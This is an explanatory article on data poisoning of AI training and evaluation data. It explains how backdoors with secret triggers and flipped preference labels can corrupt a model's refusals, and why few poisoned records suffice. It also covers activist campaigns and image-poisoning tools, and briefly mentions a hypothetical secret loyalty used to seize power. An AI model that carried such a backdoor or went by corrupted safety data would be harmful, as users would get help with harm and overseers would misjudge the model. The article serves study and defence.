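# Data Poisoning by Contributors to AI Safety Training and Evaluation Data

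## Safety training data and the people who supply it

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of a machine-learning model's training or test data to change the model's behaviour or its developer's assessment of it. Large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, learn mostly from text written by people outside the developing company. Much of their safety training data also comes from outside. This data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the term here includes the tests that check whether it does so. Paid workers rate answers, members of the public vote on them, and research groups publish datasets that other developers download. All of these people are contributors, including those who don't know that a developer is using their words.

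What a malicious contributor can achieve depends on which part of a data record they control, and the records differ between stages of training.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a model for help reading a neighbour's email without her knowledge. The model was first trained on text about that subject in pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. A record at this stage is a document, such as a web page, a code file or a forum thread, with no label marking the advice in it as good or bad. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the company's model Claude Opus 5, from sources that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and the company's own web crawler. Text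 from anyone's website could end up in such a corpus, and a contributor may not even need a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied public discussion interfaces, where a stranger can add text to somebody else's page.

Pretraining alone does not produce a model that refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found that base models, which have only been pretrained, almost never refused, while instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. Instruction tuning here means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage after pretraining. Each SFT record has a prompt and a response, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the response, token by token, given the prompt. The model learns to imitate whatever response the record contains, so it learns to refuse the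 email request if the response is a refusal and to give instructions if the response gives them. Developers also include harmless lookalikes, such as a question about recovering one's own account, paired with a proper answer. They have reason to do so, since the tuning that made models harder to attack in the same study also made them refuse more harmless prompts.

The prompt and the response in a safety training example often come from different sources, and one of those sources may be a model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes safety data whose core prompts come from four published datasets of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training). Software uses each prompt's metadata, its recorded safety category and the output of several small classifiers to choose a response mode, such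 as a refusal with a brief explanation or a reply that offers helpline information. A model then writes brief reasoning and a reply to fit that mode, and a moderation classifier removes replies it flags as unsafe. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open model family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also reused safety prompts from published collections and had another company's model, DeepSeek R1, write the responses.

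Imitation gives the model one acceptable answer per prompt. Preference data adds comparisons, so each record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used a dataset published by Anthropic, in which a paid worker wrote the prompt, saw two answers from a model and picked the better one. For the email request, the worker might see a refusal beside partly helpful instructions.

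A reward model turns those choices into scores. Its usual foundation is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. With *x* as the prompt, *y⁺* and *y⁻* as the two answers and *r* as the score, the probability that a judge prefers *y⁺* is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts *r* until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that people recorded.

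In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the model towards answers with a higher expected score. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from the SFT model. The most common algorithm for this step is PPO. Human annotators take no part in it, so, as Rando and Tramèr point out, a dishonest annotator can mislabel answers used to train the reward model but cannot label the new ones.

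Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the final model directly on the three-field records, without a reward model. It scores each answer by how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the SFT model, and widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This score replaces *r* in the formula above.

The last stage is evaluation, where each record is a test prompt with a way of scoring the answer. XSTest, a widely used set, has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse. Another model usually does the scoring. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how well models retain safety behaviour, scored the same answers with more than one grader to check whether its result depended on the choice. The graders included Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels answers unsafe, and StrongREJECT, a rubric that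 marks whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is. Public voting sites supply a different kind of test. On LMArena, visitors type a question, compare answers from two models and vote for one.

### Poisoning, backdoors and how to count them

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an attack on a model during its training stage. Corrupted evaluation data does harm later, by misleading the people who decide whether a model is fit for release, but the term can be extended to it because the contributor's method is the same.

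Some attackers try to degrade a model's performance generally, which NIST calls an availability attack. In an early case, the attacker put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam, so that a spam filter trained on those messages began to block real mail. Such attacks are usually detectable because they lower ordinary accuracy figures, and an attacker who only flips labels may need to control a large percentage of the data. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen cases. For example, a chatbot might behave normally on every topic except one product, whose dangers it plays down.

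A backdoored model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a topic or an image feature, and otherwise behaves normally. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate with and without the trigger. The rate without the trigger matters because a model that complies with every harmful request has bad safety training that ordinary tests would catch, rather than a hidden backdoor.

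The Bradley-Terry formula shows why an attacker who uses a trigger needs so few bad labels. Suppose honest annotators always prefer the refusal for a certain kind of prompt, and an attacker reverses a share *q* of those records. The score gap that best fits the data is then ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). At *q* = 5% the refusal still leads by 2.9 points, at 50% the two answers score the same, and beyond that the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. An attacker who spreads bad labels evenly over a large dataset therefore has almost no effect. But no honest annotator writes prompts containing the secret trigger, so the attacker supplies all the labels for those prompts, however few there are. This is an idealisation, since a real reward model has to learn that the trigger matters, but experiments with flipped labels support the general logic.

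Researchers report the size of an attack as either a poison rate, the share of the dataset that is poisoned, or a poison count, the number of poisoned records. A rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusal examples, and they state their SFT poison rate as a share of the refusals alone. A 2% rate is therefore 90 records, or under 0.4% of all the examples used at that stage. In pretraining, the count may be more informative, since in one experiment about 250 documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested.

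### What each contributor controls

| Contributor | Prompt | Answer | Label | Test item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web author | Any text on their own page | Any text on their own page | No | No |
| Commenter | Own comment only | Own comment only | No | No |
| Paid annotator | Often | Only if hired to write answers | Yes | Sometimes, as a safety tester |
| Ordinary user | Yes | No, the model writes it | Thumbs up or down | No |
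| Dataset publisher | Yes | Yes, unless the developer rewrites it | Yes, including safety categories | Only if the dataset is also a test |
| Benchmark author | Only if developers train on the test | Reference answers | Scoring rule | Yes |
| Arena voter | Yes | No | Yes, the vote | Yes, both question and verdict |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, where anyone can put text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it, from later stages, where attacks assume access that arbitrary web participants do not have. This distinction is fair for website owners, but it understates ordinary users' access. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes chat fine-tuning data that starts from prompts in LMArena and WildChat, both collections of conversations with members of the public. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists chats that users submit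 as feedback or agree to share, and conversations flagged for violating its usage policy.

In the NVIDIA case, the public supplied only the prompts, and other models wrote the candidate answers and chose between them. NIST uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker controls the examples but someone else labels them. The standard example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform and antivirus software labels it. Clean-label attacks exist, but they take more skill than attacks in which the attacker also writes the labels.

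Paid annotators work more directly on the model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for Claude 4, which lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among its data sources. *Anthropic*, an outside digest of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that crowd workers handle preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. If the same workforce does all three, a corrupt worker could in principle help shape a behaviour and then help grade it. LMArena voters have a similar double role, since developers cite LMArena rankings as evaluation results and NVIDIA used part of a published LMArena dataset to train the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super.

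### Why safety data is a distinctive target

There is very little safety training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training (SFT and the stages that follow it), less than 1% as many. Safety data is a small part of those 45 billion. Ettinger and colleagues report 89,642 safety prompts among the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 4%, and 11,881 among the 200,000 prompts used for DPO, about 6%. An attacker would have to place about 59 billion tokens on the web to control 1% of the pretraining data, but 1% of the DPO safety prompts is only 119 prompts. The small size also helps the defender, since a team could read 12,000 records.

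Developers copy from each other, so there are fewer original sources than the number of models suggests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes 4,000 safety examples from an earlier NVIDIA model and traces their prompts to the same four published datasets that Nemotron 3 Super draws on. Nemotron 3 Ultra reuses Super's collection of about 45,000 examples and adds translations into six languages, for about 135,000 in all. Its quality check translates each example back into English and discards those that have strayed from the original. This catches bad translations, but a poisoned example that was translated faithfully would pass. The reports show that poisoned data could spread this way, not that anyone has used this route. NVIDIA's rewriting of the answers prevents the most direct form of the attack, although the publisher's safety categories still influence the choice of response mode.

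A safety label also tends to rest on one person's judgement. In the Anthropic dataset, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest that splitting these jobs between two people would make the process more robust, but they say the dataset's creators did not explore this because one annotator per prompt already gave good results. Disagreement between honest people also makes dishonest labels harder to notice. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on clean data matched the human choice on only 73% of test pairs, which they consider a very strong result for such a difficult task. Even a good model can therefore disagree with more than a quarter of honest labels. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that organisations depend on crowdsourcing and open-source contributions for instruction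 data and find them hard to vet.

The content of safety data can also make poisoning hard to detect. In most datasets, instructions for breaking into an email account would be an anomaly that a filter could look for. Safety data deliberately includes many requests for such instructions, and preference data often includes the harmful answers too, in the rejected field. An attacker can poison a preference record by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, without adding any suspicious text. Harmful responses are easier to detect in SFT data because they don't belong there, and a moderation classifier of the kind NVIDIA uses has a decent chance of catching them. The same classifier would not catch data meant to make the model refuse too much, since a polite refusal of a harmless question contains nothing unsafe.

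### What automation removes and what it leaves

Developers have been automating more of this work, mainly for reasons other than security. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that the model assigned low probability to human-written refusals. Training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other skills, while refusals it had written itself caused neither problem. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes safety preference pairs made without human ranking, so a bribed annotator would have no rankings to corrupt. Five open models generate the answers, and automatic filters sort them. A fixed rule then ranks safe answers first for harmful prompts, and helpful answers above needless refusals for safe prompts.

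Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the rest, is essentially robust to preference poisoning because a rule scores the answers automatically, without outside labels. That protection comes from the rule-based scoring, however, and GRPO can also be used with other rewards. NVIDIA trains Nemotron 3 Super with a form of GRPO in which part of the reward comes from a model trained on human preference data, including the LMArena material, so outside labels still influence training.

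Rules can check only some safety behavior. They work for one set of tasks in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, where a document that the model reads contains a planted instruction to misuse a tool, and the model passes if it never calls that tool in the way the attacker specified. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a question about a shared email account deserved an answer, so a classifier or judge model decides, using standards it learned from somebody's data. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Super started out as a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so whoever contributed to Qwen's training data also contributed indirectly to NVIDIA's. Poisoned data can still enter through prompts even where people no longer supply answers and labels. *Nemotron 3 Super* takes the starting prompts for its automated jailbreak training from the SFT collection, whose core is still the four published datasets.

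## Why contributors corrupt data, and what organised attempts have achieved

People who corrupt AI data on purpose have different aims, and how much data they need depends largely on the aim. Changing what a chatbot says about one product takes far less data than making a model bad at programming.

Artists object to companies that train models on their work without permission, and to creative firms that then use those models to replace them. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, distinguishes data poisoning from data strikes, in which people delete or withhold their work. Some fan fiction writers have removed their stories from public view, and others have tried to poison the data by writing "not safe for work" stories. Visual artists have tools built for poisoning, such as Nightshade, which alters images so that models learn the wrong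 thing from them. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release.

Downloads are weak evidence of use, however, and even among AI's opponents, few seem interested in poisoning text or code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and used a language model to find those about a concrete action or tool directed against AI. Of the 3,312 posts it found, only 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. That category excludes most posts about Nightshade and similar image tools.

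Companies have a commercial motive to corrupt data. Moderators of Reddit's biohacking community told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were covertly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Marketers call this answer-engine optimisation. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026).

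A government that wants chatbots to repeat its version of events could use the same public forums. The study of computational propaganda by Graf and colleagues, mentioned above, examined this way of influencing pretraining data. Their experiment is evidence that a state could do this, but not that any state has. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a more extreme hypothetical attacker, who plants a secret loyalty in an advanced model and later uses it to seize power.

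### Poison Fountain

Some activists want AI to fail. Poison Fountain, a project made public in January 2026, invites website owners to feed corrupted material to the crawlers that gather training data. Its organisers write that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that an anonymous insider told the technology site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, but offers no other evidence. The project's Reddit forum looks more like one person's effort with an audience. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer who runs the service wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author and announced 11 new versions of the generator between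 February and June 2026.

Participating sites forward crawlers to a central feed, which generates a new page for every request. The pages resemble source code or technical documentation but contain mistakes, such as a program with two branches swapped. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links to this material. By default, it also marks those links as off limits to crawlers in the standard robots.txt file, so a crawler that obeys the file never collects the poison.

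Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026 and had three researchers check 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68%, which means that nearly a third of the supposed poison was sound. The code was hard to filter out all the same. When they ran it through the published cleaning steps for StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% survived, against 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. (StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, so somebody would have to upload the poison to one first.)

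Very little of it has turned up in public collections. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 pages from the feed, all from the developer's own address. Zhang and colleagues also looked up a copy of the service run by someone else and found no record of it in Common Crawl. The true total could be much higher, because commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect and pages that change with every request leave no fixed text to search for. The researchers did not train a model on the material, so they did not measure its effect.

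SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research in which a small amount of malicious data impaired a model. That finding may not apply to Poison Fountain. In the experiment where about 250 documents were enough, they were all designed to plant the same backdoor. Poison Fountain's errors are all different, so the next page won't reinforce what a model learns from one reversed branch.

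### The Reddit poisoning community

Another Reddit group, r/poisonai, has had a visible success, though probably not by corrupting training data. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Members post absurd made-up stories as news, such as one claiming that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the group wants AI models to repeat the posts, to expose how readily they present false information as fact.

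In June 2026 members spread a story that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, then displayed the claim that Trump was dead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo replied that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised updates.

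The story did not need to enter any model's training data to have this effect. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist looks for relevant web pages and generates an answer from what it finds. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the underlying models come from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. These models could have produced the false answer by summarising a bad source. This kind of attack works quickly, but the search company can also repair the damage quickly by dropping the source, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model until somebody retrains it.

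Reports often fail to distinguish poisoning a model's training data from planting content that an AI system finds by searching. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. A day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result, so the app must have found the page by searching. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research on the same weakness, in which a short snippet in a single comment could get AI agents to pass on spam or scam content fairly consistently.

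Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". It does act against covert manipulation, and said its improved detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. Judging content by whether it is likely to mislead people makes sense for human readers, but it leaves up jokes that a search tool may repeat as fact.

### How large a group needs to be

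Algorithmic collective action is researchers' term for an organised effort to steer a model through its data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal account, building on earlier work about data strikes. In the paper's setup, a fraction *α* of the people who supply a company's data agree to change their records in the same way. The main example is a freelancing platform whose software reads résumés and tags each with skills. Members of the group add an unusual feature, called the signal, to their résumés and attach the label they want the software to learn. They succeed to the extent that the software later gives that label to anyone who adds the signal.

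Two other quantities matter. One is *ξ*, the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal. The other is *Δ*, which measures how strongly those ordinary résumés favour some other label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the software always predicts the most probable label given its data, the success rate *S* satisfies

$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \Delta\,\xi\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The reasoning is that the software assigns résumés with the signal whichever label is more common among them. The group therefore has to outnumber only the honest people whose résumés happen to contain the signal.

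Suppose 30 of 30,000 résumés contain the signal by chance (*ξ* = 0.1%), and take the worst case, *Δ* = 1. The formula guarantees 90% success once *α* reaches about 1%, or 300 résumés. If the signal is ten times rarer, about 30 are enough. In both cases, the group contributes about 91% of the résumés that contain the signal. A backdoor's secret trigger is the limiting case, with *ξ* close to zero.

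Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 real résumés, training a small language model more than 2,000 times. A group that controlled both text and label succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés. When members could change only the text, those who already had the desired label added the signal, and the group needed a few hundred altered résumés. Better-trained models were easier to influence.

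By this formula, Poison Fountain is much less likely to succeed. It has no rare signal, because it is trying to change how models write ordinary code, and honest examples of ordinary code are everywhere. To make a wrong answer the most probable one, its pages would have to outnumber the correct examples of the same thing. A language model can become somewhat less reliable well before that point, but the comparison suggests that a campaign to cause general failure needs far more data than one with a narrow goal.

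Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that achieved its goal almost 100% of the time when acting alone could see its success rate fall to nearly 25% when a second group pursued its own goal in the same data. Groups also need members who are willing to take part. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the problems that later studies have found. Free-riding is a problem in most collective action because people can benefit from the result without doing any of the work.

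### Data workers, carelessness and sabotage

Paid annotators often control the label, which was the more powerful position in the résumé experiment. Some may also resent the companies they work for. Hardt and colleagues cite research that links management by algorithm in gig work to low pay, isolation, irregular hours and exhaustion, and they describe workers who built their own apps to organise. That research is about gig workers generally, and resentment among annotators would not be evidence that any of them had corrupted data.

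Annotators paid by the task have a more ordinary reason to produce bad data, since careful work takes longer. Someone who clicks at random, or asks a chatbot for the answers, wants to be paid and probably doesn't care what the model learns. The damage is also different. Random choices between two answers are wrong half the time, so if a tenth of the labels are random, only about 5% are reversed. Even if every annotator clicked at random, their labels could not teach the reward model to favour the harmful answer.

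Annotators who copy from a chatbot could do more harm without meaning to, because their mistakes would tend to match. Account fraud makes a saboteur harder to trace. If several people share one account, or one person works under several names, the developer's provenance records (who supplied each item and what happened to it afterwards) are wrong.

Carelessness also makes sabotage easier. When Hardt and colleagues randomised the labels on part of their data, the organised group needed fewer members to succeed, because the honest data contradicted the group's data less consistently. A developer who tolerates sloppy annotation because the errors average out therefore reduces the number of colluding annotators an attack would need.

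None of the campaigns described above is a confirmed case of sabotaged safety data. Poison Fountain, r/poisonai and the peptide sellers all worked through public web pages, and none tried to corrupt refusal examples or preference labels.

### Protest, self-defence and harm to users

Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, compares poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to move to the back of a bus, and with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. The comparison with Parks is weak because she refused openly and the police arrested her for it, whereas Poison Fountain's members are anonymous and their method depends on nobody noticing. The salt is a much closer comparison, and it shares a drawback with poisoning, which is that both affect customers before they affect the owner.

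Others defend poisoning as self-protection. Thomson, who teaches digital media, compares it to the make-up patterns that artists designed to defeat facial recognition, and sees it as a response to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) also treats it as a response to unequal ownership of data and violations of privacy, but argues for "a state of mind, not vigilantism". This defence is most convincing when poisoning mainly affects whoever took the data. The Discourse plugin comes fairly close to meeting that condition, because it warns crawlers away first.

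Some collective action also has little effect on other people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which inserting one song into randomly chosen playlists in a music recommender's training data made the system recommend that song more often, while recommendations for other users stayed largely the same. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the participants are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's.

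General sabotage is harder to justify, because the people who rely on a model had no part in collecting its data. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large AI companies filter their data heavily, while the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. If so, indiscriminate poisoning is more likely to harm those systems than the companies it targets. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that manipulating models is often possible but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made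 content.

Neither defence applies easily to safety data. If an activist who fears machine intelligence manages to corrupt a model's refusals, the model remains about as capable as before but becomes more likely to help someone do harm.

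## Image cloaking and image poisoning tools

People have been altering their own pictures to mislead AI models since at least 2020, and researchers have been working on ways to undo the alterations for almost as long. Both sides have published their methods and results, which makes their work useful evidence about data poisoning. The two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the project page for LightShed, a method for removing their effects.

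A cloaking tool protects one person's face or artistic style by making a model learn it wrongly. A poisoning tool uses the same technique but is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses it.

### How a small change to the pixels works

An image model first runs each picture through a feature extractor, a network that turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Pictures that the model treats as similar have similar features. People and feature extractors are sensitive to different things, so a change to the pixels that a person barely notices can change the features a great deal.

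Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, write the search for such a change as

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^{a})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| < p$$

Here *x* is the original picture and *δ* is the change to its pixels. The anchor, *xᵃ*, is a picture of whatever the model should mistake *x* for. *F* is the feature extractor, *D* measures the distance between two sets of features, ‖*δ*‖ measures how visible the change is, and *p* is the limit on visibility. The software repeatedly adjusts *δ* to bring the altered picture's features closer to the anchor's while keeping the change's visibility below *p*. Nightshade makes 500 adjustments per picture, which takes about a minute and a half on a good graphics card.

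If *x* is a photo of a dog and the anchor is an image of a cat, the altered image still looks like a dog to a person but resembles a cat to the model. The caption "dog" remains correct, so this is clean-label poisoning.

Users rarely have access to the developer's feature extractor, so the tool uses a public one to choose how to alter the image. The protection works only if the alteration also works against the developer's extractor.

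### Fawkes and Glaze

Fawkes, an academic tool released in July 2020, is for people who don't want facial recognition companies to identify them from photos they post online. The user cloaks each photo before posting it. A company that collects the photos then stores misleading features under the user's name. When somebody later submits an uncloaked photo of the user, such as one from a security camera, its features don't match the stored ones, so the system should name the wrong person. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

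Glaze protects artists from style mimicry. A mimic can download as few as 20 works by one artist, fine-tune an open image generator on them in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, and produce new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze shifts the features of each work towards a different style, so that the fine-tuned model associates the artist with the wrong one. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that a target style close to the artist's own gives weak protection, while a very different one requires visible changes.

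Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, surveyed 1,156 members of the artist community about their cloaking tool, and 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the value of their art, while 93% rated the protection successful. A follow-up survey of 151 artists covered harder cases. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, 87.2% still rated the protection successful, and the success rate stayed above 85% against the countermeasures the researchers tried.

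### Nightshade and concept sparsity

Glaze works when most of the images in a small fine-tuning set are cloaked. Nightshade is meant for cases where a few altered images enter the very large training set of a general-purpose model. It aims to make the model draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, such as a cow when a user asks for a car, without a secret trigger.

In a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures, very few are about any one thing, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appear with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. Even "dog" appears with only about 0.1%. So an attacker who wants to change what "dog" means only has to compete with the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

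Nightshade also gives each poisoned picture a greater effect on the model. Ordinary photos of dogs vary in pose, background and caption, so each one moves the model's parameters in a slightly different direction and some of the changes cancel out. Nightshade's captions focus on the target word, and its anchors are typical pictures of a single substitute, so the poisoned examples all move the parameters in the same direction.

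In one set of tests, the researchers updated already trained models, including SDXL (a version of the open image generator Stable Diffusion), with 100,000 new pictures. When the update included about 50 Nightshade pictures, 70–80% of the images the models produced for the poisoned word showed the wrong thing, compared with under 8% for unpoisoned models. With 200 Nightshade pictures, the figure was over 84%. A cruder attack, which put the wrong captions on unaltered pictures, needed 750 mislabeled pictures to reach 85%.

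This result depends heavily on the update. The finished models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, but the update did not include those pictures. If a word appears with 0.04% of pictures, an update of 100,000 pictures contains only about 40 clean examples that mention it, fewer than the 50 poisoned ones.

Training from scratch on a full-sized dataset would be much harder to poison. Shan and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. The number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of related clean ones and averaged about 2% of them, or roughly 45. In LAION-Aesthetic, about 620,000 pictures relate to "dragon", and 2% of that is over 12,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiment, but it suggests that the figure of 50 pictures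 applies to updates and small models. The 250-document backdoor mentioned earlier did not have to outweigh clean examples, because its trigger was secret.

Even so, 2% is far less than the majority that Hardt and colleagues' formula requires to guarantee a result. The formula treats every record as having equal influence on the model, but Nightshade's pictures have much more influence than average.

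The damage also spread to related concepts. When 100 poisoned pictures targeted one concept in SDXL, the attack succeeded 85% of the time for that concept, 76% for its closest neighbours and 5% for unrelated concepts. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still got the concept wrong 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones. Ruining the model's output in general took far more poison. Image quality fell below that of a 2017 model when the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, a total of 25,000 pictures, or a fifth of the data in the update.

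An attacker doesn't need to know which model the developer uses. When the researchers made 200 poisoned pictures with one of four models and used them to train another, the attack succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

They also tested several defences, using 300 poisoned pictures per concept. One filter removed pictures with an unusually high training loss, meaning the model found them hard to learn. Another removed pictures that seemed not to match their captions. Each caught 47% of the poison, flagged 10% of clean pictures, and reduced the attack's success by less than 5%. The attack needs so few poisoned pictures that the 159 left after filtering were more than enough. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one reduced success by less than 6%, because the captioning software usually described the poisoned picture of a dog as a dog.

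These are laboratory results on models that the researchers trained or updated themselves. Shan and colleagues describe no commercial model that Nightshade has damaged.

### Attempts to remove the protection

The filters in those tests looked for pictures that were odd in some general way. Defences worked much better when researchers studied the cloaking and poisoning tools themselves.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they cloaked the 70% of photos that a company would have collected and checked whether a recognition system still identified the person in the untouched 30%. They found that a developer who knew about the tools could defeat them by running public photos through the same software and training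 the feature extractor to treat the cloaked and original versions of a face alike. The resulting system identified people with high accuracy. A developer could also train a detector that spotted cloaked photos almost perfectly.

Developers do not need to know about cloaking tools to defeat them. MagFace, a better recognition model published in March 2021, made Fawkes ineffective eight months after Fawkes was released. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that the tools could leave some people worse off, because cautious people who trust a cloak may post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

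Glaze had a similar problem. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that its protection weakened considerably when they fine-tuned with a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used in their tests, even before they tried to remove the protection. The person copying an artist's style chooses the script, so the artist can't rely on it being one that Glaze protects against.

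They then tried four removal methods, mostly built from ordinary image-processing tools such as upscalers, against Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned a model on 18 protected pictures and generated new images from ten prompts. Paid online judges compared these imitations with ones from models trained on unprotected art. The researchers concluded that people could easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations were indistinguishable in quality from those made with unprotected art. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' limits. The judges may therefore have missed fine differences in style, though an artist's customers are often not artists either.

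*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested Nightshade, which Hönig and colleagues did not. Its system detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures in the test without flagging any clean ones, and it could also remove the poison. Because anyone can download Nightshade, the team could produce as many poisoned examples as they liked and train a network to recognise what the software adds. The network reconstructs the added pattern, which is then subtracted to give a cleaned picture.

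Martin and colleagues suggest that this works so well because the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture have a regular structure that a detector can learn. The structure closely follows the picture's content, and applying both tools to the same picture makes it easier to detect.

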